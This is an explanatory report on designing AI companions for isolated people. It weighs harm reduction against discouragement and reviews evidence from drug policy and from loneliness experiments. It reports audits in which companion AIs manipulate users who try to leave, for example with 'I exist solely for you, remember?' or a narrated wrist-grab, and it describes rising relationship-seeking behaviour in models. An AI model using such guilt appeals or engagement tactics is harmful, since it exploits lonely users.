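# Harm reduction or discouragement: how AI companions for isolated people should be designed

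## What are the two approaches to designing AI companions?

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for ongoing company or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, which let a user chat for months with the same character, who plays a friend, a partner or someone from fiction. Other people use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT in much the same way. Many of these users are lonely, and some have hardly anyone else to talk to. Designers can respond in two ways. Harm reduction, a term from drug policy, means accepting that the conversations will continue and making them less dangerous. Discouragement means designing the product so that people use it less or turn to other people instead.

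Researchers disagree about which systems count as companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) limits the term to systems designed to support long-term bonds. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition suits the design question better because most companionship use happens on products that weren't designed for it.

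The clearest evidence that people seek companionship mainly from general-purpose AI comes from Britain. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, sampled to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for emotional support, company or social contact; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Of the 33%, 68% had used a general-purpose system and 5% had used one designed for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found a similar pattern in the US, where 83% of people who used AI for personal purposes had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

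The dedicated apps still matter more than those percentages suggest, because their users seem to form closer bonds with the AI. De Freitas describes a study that asked users to rate how close they felt to their AI and to the people in their lives. Replika users rated the AI above every human relationship except a close family member, while ChatGPT users rated it below all of them.

### How many people use AI for company?

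Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what surveys ask. The Elon survey classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", but it counted people who used AI to amuse themselves, as 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when feeling lonely. That is close to the result in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), where 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys nearly agree when they measure the same thing, even though 27% is almost seven times 4%. Use also varies with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot.

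The British figure of 33% covers a broad set of purposes, and it comes from people who had signed up for an experiment that involved talking to an AI, so it may be too high. The upward trend is less doubtful. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes growing use of this kind among people who already have AI tools.

Estimates for teenagers vary even more. The widely repeated finding that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). The survey counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and nearly half of the respondents regarded AI companions mainly as tools or programs. Only 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that included practising conversation and role-play as well as friendship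 and romance. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In the most recent large survey, Gallup polled more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them used AI as a companion.

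A cautious estimate is that about one in twenty American adults uses AI specifically for company, that perhaps twice as many use it for emotional support, and that young people do both much more.

### Lonely people and isolated people

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. Social isolation is having few relationships and little contact with others, whether or not it hurts. A married man with a full diary can therefore be lonely without being isolated. Researchers measure the two conditions with different questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues used the UCLA-8 for loneliness and the Lubben-6, which asks about the relatives and friends a person can count on, for social connectedness. Lonelier people in their sample tended to be less connected, but a designer cannot assume that a particular user with one condition also has the other.

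An isolated user, then, is someone who uses an AI companion and has few people to talk to. One respondent to the Elon survey described living "a very isolated life due to my health conditions" and relying on AI for social needs. But such users are probably a minority, at least among the young, since about 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users in the sample would still have such a friendship.

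Companion users in the Gallup survey reported more loneliness than others, but the survey could not determine whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI use affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Loneliness is also not the only motive. When the research institute Data & Society asked people when in the day they turned to chatbots, they usually answered, "When I'm alone." Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* explains that some of them wanted relief from being alone, while others used the chatbot as a refuge. An opinion piece in the Coast Reporter cites a preliminary study in which loneliness was not measurably related to wanting a relationship with an AI. The main predictor was a desire to explore romantic fantasies safely.

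### What each design does

Both approaches are reactions to a third, which is to maximise engagement, meaning how much time people spend with a companion and how often they come back. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with hundreds of millions of users, as a product whose developers explicitly optimised for engagement. The crudest methods appear when a user tries to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation at that moment. One companion said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another narrated grabbing the user's wrist. Milder methods are easy to miss. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist a break-up, points out that many of these products end every conversational turn with a follow-up question, which loving partners do not do.

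Users notice some of this. In the Elon survey, 27% said their bot at times wanted to keep them talking, though only 6% said it discouraged them from talking with other people. General-purpose assistants also show relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a personal bond through claimed feelings, self-disclosure, signs of investment in the user and the like. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour and found that scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

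A harm-reduction design keeps the companion available and removes what makes it dangerous. De Freitas proposes keeping constant availability, validation and empathic replies, while removing guilt appeals, simulated distress at parting, abrupt updates that change the companion's character, and erratic responses to a user in crisis. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* adds that a companion should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it, and should accept the end of the relationship gracefully. Some proposals go further, such as the suggestion in *Digital Companionship* (2025) that the screens a new user sees could present emotional use as a common and healthy way of coping, to counter stigma. Harm reduction does not require this, because a company can keep the service open without telling people it is good for them, which is a question for evidence.

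The approach works only if developers can remove the dangerous features. A contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they can't, at least for young users, because engineered dependence and the exploitation of adolescents result from the business incentives and the technology. On this view, some systems need categorical limits on design and deployment.

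A discouraging design is meant to get people to use the companion less, or to spend more time with other people instead. It can do this with four degrees of force.

The gentlest method is steering, in which the companion suggests human contact, such as a call to a friend, or helps to arrange it, and leaves the choice to the user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes going further by including the companion in conversations with partners, relatives or friends, so that it supports those relationships instead of competing with them for attention.

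The next option is friction, which makes continued use slower or more of a nuisance. Examples include a reminder to take a break, a daily time limit, and a companion that stops replying after midnight. The user can still return, but has to wait or make an effort. Much depends on who sets the limit. Knox and colleagues use the example of a person who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. A time limit that such a person chooses serves the second wish, but one that the company imposes may match neither.

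A stronger measure is for the system to refuse the role of companion. It still answers questions and helps with tasks, but it does not act as a friend. *Tool or Companion?* argues that presenting these systems as social is itself misleading, because the user confides in a system that responds without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability. Someone who accepts that argument will think that improving an artificial friend's behavior makes the misleading framing more persuasive.

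The last step is exclusion, which bars some people, usually by age, from using the product as a companion at all. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) states that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18.

### One evening, three replies

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A widower works from home and talks to an AI companion for two hours every night. His sister has invited him to dinner tomorrow, and tonight he tells the companion he plans to skip it.

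A companion that maximises engagement might reply: "Honestly, I'm relieved. I'd have missed you. Shall we go back to the story about your year in Lisbon?" The reply rewards him for staying in, claims a feeling and ends on a question. Its designer either assumes that he wants whatever keeps him typing or has not asked whether he does. The claim that it would have missed him may work especially well on him. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets, and so have fewer others to look after, are particularly open to software that appears to need them.

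Under a harm-reduction design, the reply might be: "All right. You can talk to me tomorrow evening either way. Is it the dinner you don't feel up to, or has it been a bad week? Your sister may worry, so it could be worth sending her a message." The designer expects him to use the companion tomorrow whatever it tells him, and thinks the two hours may be doing him some good. On this view, the danger is that the companion will respond badly, for instance by flattering his decision or missing a sign of despair.

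With a discouraging design, the companion's gentlest reply might be, "You told me you came home from her last dinner in a good mood. Could you go for an hour? I can help you write to her, and we can leave our talk for another night." This reply assumes more, namely that he is able to go, that the dinner would do him more good than the conversation, and that the conversation is part of the reason he stays at home. Any of these could be wrong. For example, he may find dinner at his sister's without his wife harder to bear than staying at home.

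Knox and colleagues say a companion harms its user if he ends up worse off than he would have been either with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Designers who favor harm reduction mostly compare a companion with a better-designed one, while those who favor discouragement mostly compare it with having none. Without a companion, the widower might spend the evening with his sister or watching television, and we can't tell which from the record of his two hours a night. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use may be enjoying a companion casually, getting some extra reassurance, or making it central to how they manage their emotions.

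The two approaches overlap a good deal on a single evening, and a stranger comparing the two replies might think they came from versions of the same product. Both replies mention the sister, and neither pleads with him to stay.

The two approaches conflict when he ignores the suggestion every night for three months. Under harm reduction, his access stays the same. The companion raises the subject less often, or drops it if he asks, and the quality of its conversation doesn't decline. The designer watches for other things, such as whether he is sleeping and whether he has begun to talk about dying. A designer committed to discouragement takes the ninety refusals as evidence that suggestion is too weak, and adds restrictions in stages. The first is a one-hour limit. Next, the system helps with his invoices but won't keep him company, and in the end the designer perhaps closes his account.

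A designer who wants to discourage use of the companion can also choose only to encourage the user to see other people, however often he declines. The product may then behave almost identically to a harm-reduction one, but the two designers measure success differently. Suppose that after a year the user still talks to the companion for two hours a night, sleeps well, and has not visited his sister once. The harm-reduction designer can call that a tolerable result, while the other has to call it a failure, even though a stricter product might have ended the conversations without getting him to visit her.

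## What is harm reduction in public health, and how well has it worked?

A designer who accepts that a widower spends two hours a night with an AI companion, provided he sleeps well, is using a standard that health workers first applied to people who inject drugs. The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) defines harm reduction as policies, programmes and practices that aim primarily to reduce the bad health, social and economic effects of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". A programme can therefore qualify whether or not it lowers consumption.

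### From clean needles to e-cigarettes

Harm reduction was practised before it had that name. In the 1920s the Rolleston Committee, a group of British physicians, recommended that doctors prescribe narcotics to some addicted patients so that they could lead useful lives. The modern movement owes more to drug users. *Harm Reduction* (Marlatt, 1996) describes how users in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, or Junkie League, in 1980 as a kind of trade union, which negotiated with officials over methadone, syringes, policing and housing. Its influence led to Amsterdam's first needle exchange in 1984. The city's health service delivered clean syringes in bulk once a week, and the Junkiebond handed them out and collected the used ones. HIV was then spreading through shared needles, and the number of syringes exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

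Amsterdam also ran a "Methadone Bus", which parked on side streets and served whoever lined up. Methadone is a long-acting opioid that patients swallow. It prevents withdrawal, so a person who takes it daily has less need to inject heroin. Doctors call this opioid agonist treatment. Liverpool and the surrounding Merseyside region developed their own programme in the mid-1980s, also in response to HIV, and some doctors there prescribed heroin itself. The phrase "harm reduction" had appeared in the British Medical Journal by 1987, according to Martin's *Historical Vocabulary of Addiction, Vol. II*. Liverpool hosted the first international conference on harm reduction in 1990.

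Later measures dealt with overdose. In supervised consumption rooms, people take drugs they have brought while trained staff watch for trouble. Take-home naloxone programmes give drug users and the people around them a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Similar reasoning applies to e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco and so expose users to lower levels of disease-causing chemicals than smoking does.

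Harm Reduction International's *The Global State of Harm Reduction 2024* (2024) counted 93 countries with at least one needle programme, 94 with opioid agonist treatment, 34 with take-home naloxone and 18 with drug consumption rooms. These counts overstate how available the services are, since a country with a single needle exchange is included. *Addressing policy barriers to scaling up needle and syringe programmes* (Fontaine, Day and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2% of people who inject drugs live in countries where needle programmes have high coverage.

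### How practitioners work

One example of harm reduction in practice comes from an American HIV clinic, where Hawk, Coulter and colleagues (2017) interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff for *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings*. A staff member recalled a patient who injected drugs every day but kept missing her HIV medicine. Her clinician told her that if she could remember to inject daily, she could remember to take her pills first. The staff member said the patient's virus later became undetectable and stayed that way.

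The clinician did not require her to stop injecting. Harm reduction practitioners don't make abstinence a condition of help or assume it is the goal, but they don't dismiss it either. The International Harm Reduction Association ranks possible aims by how achievable they are, with keeping people alive as the most urgent and abstinence as desirable but hard to reach. It values any movement in the right direction, partly because it holds that small gains for many people do more for a community than large gains for a few.

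Hawk and colleagues argue that people persist in harmful behaviour because it gives them something, and that clinicians have to find out what that is in order to help. Staff therefore warn patients about actual dangers without moral judgement. They suggest and explain treatment, but the patient decides. A patient who misses a goal or goes backwards keeps access to care, a principle that Hawk and colleagues call "accountability without termination".

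At this clinic, 87% of patients had the virus under control, although many had unstable housing, mental illness or drug problems. The clinic's leaders partly credited harm reduction, but the study had no comparison clinic, so other features of the care could explain the result.

### The arithmetic of total harm

A practitioner can judge success one patient at a time. A government also has to ask whether making drug use safer will lead more people to use drugs. The psychologist Robert MacCoun supplied the standard way to think about this in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), which separates three strategies that drug policy had tended to run together. Prevalence reduction lowers the number of people who use a drug. Quantity reduction lowers how much each of them uses. Harm reduction, in MacCoun's narrow sense, lowers the average damage per use, including damage to people who don't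 use the drug at all. The three combine by multiplication:

total harm = number of users × times use per user × average harm per unit of use

The formula shows how much extra use a safety measure can tolerate. Multiply the first two terms to get total use, U, and call the average harm per use h, so that total harm is U × h. Suppose a measure cuts harm per use by a share r, while total use rises by a share g. The new total is

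U(1 + g) × h(1 − r)

This is smaller than the old total when (1 + g)(1 − r) is less than 1. Rearranged, the condition is

g < r/(1 − r)

If a measure removes 40% of the harm per use (r = 40%), use must rise by 0.4/0.6, or about 67%, before total harm returns to its original level. Suppose 1,000 people each use a drug 100 times a year, and each use does one unit of harm, for a total of 100,000 units. The measure brings the total down to 60,000. Use would then have to rise from 100,000 occasions a year to almost 167,000 to bring the total back to 100,000 units.

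| Fall in harm per use | Rise in total use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 90% | 900% |

A rise in use can therefore easily cancel a small safety improvement, but it would have to be very large to cancel a large one. New users and heavier use both count toward that rise, and their effects multiply. If 30% more people use the drug and each uses it 30% more often, total use rises by 69%, which is just enough to cancel a 40% reduction in harm per use.

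The same calculation applies to policies that discourage use. A policy that cuts use by a fifth leaves total harm unchanged if the remaining use becomes 25% more harmful, and raises it if the increase is larger. Drug prohibition may make the remaining use more harmful. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) describes an earlier analysis that listed nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm, more than half of which came mainly from the drug's illegality or the enforcement of the law.

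The average in the formula can mislead, however, because for most drugs a small number of heavy users consume most of the supply and account for most of the damage. MacCoun and Martin use this to explain why harm from cocaine in the US stayed high even as the number of users fell. If mainly light users quit, prevalence falls considerably but total harm barely changes. Similarly, a surge of occasional new users may add less harm than the break-even figure implies.

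A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. For example, research reviewed in the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* found that air bags reduced deaths in road accidents by 14% to 26%, but deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car went up. And the formula leaves out any benefits of the activity, which is a serious omission for AI companions if they relieve loneliness.

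### What the studies found

The evidence for needle exchange is consistent but doesn't come from randomised trials, because few researchers would randomly deny people clean needles. Aspinall and colleagues (2014), in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs*, pooled 12 studies and found that people with access to the programmes had about a third lower risk of HIV infection, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. In the six better-designed studies, the reduction was 58% and unlikely to be due to chance. People who visit an exchange may also differ from those who don't. Exchanges attract both careful injectors and those in the most danger, so the bias could make the programmes look more or less effective than they are. Fontaine and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence strong enough to call for expansion,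 and describe the programmes as effective and affordable.

Opioid agonist treatment has stronger support because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy for opioid dependence* (Mattick et al., 2009) compared methadone, which is itself an opioid, with treatments that took people off opioids without a replacement drug, such as detoxification or drug-free rehabilitation. In the six trials that measured heroin use by tests or self-report, patients on methadone were about a third less likely to be using heroin.

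Those trials recorded too few deaths to show whether methadone saves lives. The best evidence on that comes from studies that follow patients for years. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo et al., 2017) combined 19 such studies with more than 120,000 methadone patients. About 11 in 1,000 died per year in treatment, compared with 36 in 1,000 out of it. Some of that gap probably reflects who leaves treatment, because people in crisis are more likely both to drop out and to die, but the gap is large for this alone to explain.

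The evidence for supervised consumption is thinner. The best-known study, Marshall and colleagues' *Reduction in overdose mortality after the opening of North America's first medically supervised safer injecting facility* (2011), examined a site that opened in Vancouver in 2003. It found that the rate of fatal overdoses fell by 35% within 500 metres of the site, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. The study covers only one facility, in an unusual neighbourhood. Hawk and colleagues cite research in which such sites increased enrolment in detoxification and did not increase public disorder, which is relevant to two of the most common complaints about them.

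The latest version of Cochrane's review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, published in August 2026, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine patches, gum and similar products, and 5 in 100 with no help or only counselling. Cochrane has high confidence in the comparison with patches and gum, which draws on 11 studies and 4,114 people. It has less confidence in the comparison with counselling or no help, because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

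Other reviews have reached the same conclusion. HealthDay's *Nicotine e-cigarettes most effective in helping smokers quit* (2026) describes an overview of 14 earlier reviews in which all 21 pooled comparisons leaned towards e-cigarettes. But the advantage may be smaller against the best alternative. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), the pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh points out that the trials used varied regimens, so they don't show that vaping works better than a patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling. Even with e-cigarettes, at least 90 of every 100 smokers in these trials failed to quit.

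### How abstinence-only programmes compare

Programmes that accept only abstinence have a weaker record, though much of the evidence concerns a different group, school pupils. Marlatt reports a survey of more than 5,000 pupils in a California programme that sent police officers into classrooms with a "no use" message. Seventy percent rated its effect as neutral or negative, and fewer than 15% thought it had influenced their decisions about drugs. Teenagers may misjudge what influences them, so a meta-analysis that Marlatt also describes is more informative. It compared programmes in which experts lectured pupils with programmes in which pupils and teachers discussed drugs openly, and only the open discussion programmes had any positive effect.

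The failure of school programmes does not show that needle exchanges work. Those programmes try to prevent people from starting to use drugs, while needle exchanges serve people who started long ago, and a society could sensibly run both. The methadone trials make a fairer comparison because both groups were already addicted. "Housing first" programmes, which give homeless people services without requiring them to stop drinking or taking drugs, offer another. Hawk and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes reduce both alcohol use and the cost of care.

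The National Academies concede that a policy aimed only at abstinence could, in a particular case, reduce total harm more than any alternative. Which policy reduces harm most depends on how many people abstain and what happens to those who don't.

### Does safety encourage risk?

The most testable objection to harm reduction is risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. A 1975 study of car safety concluded that people drove so much more dangerously in safer cars that they more than cancelled the benefit. Later research refuted that conclusion, according to the National Academies. Drivers did speed more, but not enough to cancel the benefit, and deaths and injuries still fell.

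Studies of sex education gave opponents even less support. None of 11 studies that examined how often teenagers had sex found a significant increase after courses on safer sex. Four studies of schools that gave out condoms found little sign that more pupils became sexually active. But a measure can avoid encouraging risk and still accomplish very little. In Seattle, pupils took large numbers of free condoms but did not use condoms more often overall, probably because the free ones replaced those they would have got elsewhere.

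Risk compensation seems to depend on whether people notice the protection. The National Academies quote a traffic researcher who found no measurable change in behaviour when safety measures were largely invisible to the driver. Drivers can feel better brakes, so they are likely to drive faster. Smokers likewise tend to smoke low-tar cigarettes more intensively.

For drugs, MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, concludes that many programmes, including syringe distribution, reduce harm without an offsetting rise in risky behaviour. The evidence on tobacco was less consistent, and methodological problems in all these fields mean that sceptics can still dispute the findings. Naloxone has provoked a similar argument, since people who expect to be rescued might take larger doses. The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn’t Save Lives?*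 replies that governments can also prevent addiction and expand treatment. If those policies kept the rate of opioid use constant, more naloxone would reduce deaths even if some people took more risks. The article makes a good case against withholding naloxone, but concedes that distributing it may not be enough on its own.

E-cigarettes are the hardest case. The trials Cochrane reviewed enrolled people who already smoked, so they cannot show how many teenagers who would never have smoked take up vaping. The table above suggests that if vaping is far less harmful than smoking, nicotine use would have to rise enormously before total harm increased. But teenagers would bear the new harm while adult smokers got the benefit, and a fall in total harm wouldn't settle whether this is fair. For tobacco products in general, the National Academies consider it a worse mistake to wrongly accept a product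 as safer than to wrongly reject one.

### Disapproval and continued addiction

Other critics object to the message harm reduction sends. *Harm reduction and decriminalization in the United States* (1996) argues that needle exchange and medical marijuana do serious harm to society, even though they look like a reasonable compromise. On this view, public disapproval helps keep people away from drugs, and a state that hands out needles appears to condone injecting.

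Part of that claim is a prediction about drug use, which evidence can test. MacCoun suggests three questions to find out how much of a person's opposition to needle exchange depends on the prediction. Would you still oppose needle exchange if it reduced total harm? If so, would you oppose it even if drug use did not increase? If so, would you oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless? If someone answers yes to all three, their opposition doesn't depend on the prediction, and no study of needle exchange could change their mind.

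Many people seem to hold a mixture of these views. In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,050 Californians, MacCoun found that 86% favoured building safer skateboarding parks but only 50% favoured clean needles for heroin users. In a second survey, on risks from fast food to illegal immigration, people who found an activity disgusting were especially likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer. Their preference did not depend on whether they thought the activity was harmless or nobody else's business.

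MacCoun also asked liberal students about ritual female circumcision, and they preferred preventing it to making it safer, the reverse of their view on heroin. Moral outrage again seemed to explain their answer better than judgements about harm did. So supporters of needle exchange would also refuse to make some practices safer. People can have good reasons for such a refusal, beyond squeamishness, but acting on it leaves those who continue the practice exposed to dangers that someone could have removed.

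The remaining objection is that harm reduction gives up on people by settling for continued addiction. E-cigarettes provide some evidence for this. In Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still using them at six months, so many had replaced one nicotine habit with another.

Whether long-term vaping counts as failure depends on the alternative. The Cochrane review's lead author, Nicola Lindson, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that for people who still smoke, the relevant comparison is with smoking. A smoker who switches to vaping for years is better off than one who keeps smoking, but worse off than one who quits both. Practitioners also argue that accepting addiction today needn't mean accepting it forever, and the rise in detoxification enrolment around supervised injection sites supports them. That argument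 is weaker where a service offers no next step. For former smokers who vape, the next step would be help with quitting nicotine altogether, and Cochrane also reviews the evidence on ways to quit vaping.

### Recent reversals

Official support for harm reduction has spread but become less secure. More countries than ever recognise harm reduction in national policy, according to Harm Reduction International's *Global State of Harm Reduction* (2025), but in January 2025 the US abruptly withdrew funding that many services abroad relied on. *Keeping Harm Reduction Alive* (Cortez Licona, 2025) lists both gains and setbacks. Colombia opened a second consumption room. In Australia, New South Wales introduced drug checking, which tests illegal drugs for contaminants, while Queensland became the first state to ban it.

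The country of Georgia went furthest, closing all its commercial opioid agonist programmes and planning to move about 15,000 patients to remote state-run sites. The government has kept the treatment, but distance makes regular doses harder to get. If many patients drop out as a result, the cohort studies of methadone suggest more of them will die.

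## Does talking to an AI companion relieve loneliness, and for how long?

The main benefit companies claim for AI companions is relief from loneliness. If a nightly conversation makes the widower less lonely, a designer who takes it away has to offer him something in its place. In experiments so far, people usually feel less lonely right after talking to an AI companion, but nobody has shown that weeks of such conversations, by themselves, leave people less lonely in general.

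### Momentary and usual loneliness

Most of the studies use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The long version has 20 statements, such as "I have nobody to talk to", and people mark how often each one describes them. A short version has three, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

Researchers can use these statements to measure either momentary or usual loneliness. To measure momentary loneliness, they ask how people feel just before and just after a conversation. If they instead ask how often people feel this way, and ask again weeks later, they get something closer to usual loneliness, which can stay the same while momentary loneliness rises and falls every day. A man who feels better from nine to eleven each night but wakes up as lonely as ever would show a large improvement on the momentary measure and none on the other.

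Loneliness scores can change without any intervention. Students often become less lonely as a term goes on, and people who join a study during a bad spell tend to feel better later. Without a comparison group, this improvement can look like an effect of the chatbot. The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with, since it may help more than sitting in silence but less than a phone call.

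Because the scales differ, researchers often divide a change in score by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary, and report the result as d or g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on momentary loneliness. In one, online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the AI (d = 0.25) and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person (d = 0.24). It fell slightly among those who watched YouTube, but that drop could be due to chance. Among those who did nothing, it rose from 41 to 46.

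De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the AI relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. Loneliness fell by similar amounts in the two groups, but they contained only 54 and 46 people, too few to rule out a real difference. The person was also a stranger, another online worker whom the researchers paid to chat by text for 15 minutes, and a friend might have done better. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

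Two findings count against the possibility that participants reported relief because they had worked out what the researchers hoped to find. The weaker one is that participants had predicted less relief than they went on to report. The stronger one comes from a further experiment with 713 people, which asked about loneliness only once, after the chat. People who had talked to the companion scored 25.6, compared with 36.9 for people who had used a chatbot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion (d = 0.40). Any irritation from spending fifteen minutes with such a limited chatbot probably explains little of the gap, because doing so left loneliness almost unchanged in a similar experiment.

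### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots running on GPT-4: a caring companion named Jessie, a formal assistant that would discuss most topics but offered no emotional replies, or a limited chatbot.

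| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness (points out of 100) | Feeling heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 71 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 25 |
| Limited chatbot | −0.5 | 12 |

Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in relief than people's ratings of the chatbot's conversational skill. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants gave all these ratings after the same conversation, and a good mood may have raised all of them. The random assignment is more convincing because the model was the same each time, so the instructions and presentation must have made the difference.

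The formal assistant relieved loneliness only about a quarter as much as the companion did, which is a problem for designers who want an AI system to refuse the role of companion. But the experiment did not test which parts of Jessie's manner people needed. A system might make people feel heard by listening well, without claiming to have feelings or to miss them.

### A week of daily chats

To see whether the relief lasts, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 314 completed all seven days. A control group of 362 people simply reported their loneliness once a day. The companion users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after (d = 0.20). It dropped most on the first day and by similar amounts on each of the next six.

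The relief from chatting recurred but did not build up over time. Companion users who had just finished a chat scored 4.2 points lower on loneliness than the control group on day two, and the gap was the same on day five. Loneliness fell by four points in both groups between those days, so without a control group, that decline would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

In the later review, De Freitas calls the relief "acute rather than durable". Even this may overstate the relief people feel in the hours between sessions, because the comparison with the control group used scores taken straight after a chat. Also, 23% of companion users dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

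### Two weeks with a chatbot or a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, instead studied how lonely people usually feel. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, some students texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day about what they had done.

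The students completed the UCLA scale at the start and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student had become less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the one-sentence journal, though students reported less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that Sam worked like "a digital painkiller", easing the symptom for a while but leaving the loneliness in place.

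The researchers kept the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the students with human partners carried on, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those with the journal. About a third of the human pairs also exchanged contact details. The experiment therefore compared Sam with a possible new friend on the same campus, who could invite you to a game night, rather than just with text messages from a stranger.

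### Three weeks or more

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle, a comparison activity without company, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They checked screenshots to make sure participants did so. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups at any point.

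The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect with people on days 7 and 14, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but not on day 21. This could mean that the chatbot had made them more sociable or that their social needs were going unmet, since participants were asked whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to right now.

The one randomised trial in students that found a lasting benefit tested a rather different product, Flourish, an app in which an AI coach chats with users and recommends exercises. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 American undergraduates to the app or to a waiting list for six weeks. On a scale from 3 to 9, average loneliness fell from 5.58 to 5.10 with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 without it. The gap at the end was a little under a fifth of a standard deviation.

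Guingrich and Graziano's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it would have failed to detect an effect that small about four times in five. Their result therefore rules out a large benefit from Replika but not a slight one.

It is also unclear how much the AI's companionship contributed to the result. Flourish encourages users to pay compliments, express gratitude and have meaningful conversations with other people, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that these actions helped. The trial is therefore better evidence for an AI that encourages contact with other people than for one that keeps users company. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so the app users' expectations could also have contributed. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it.

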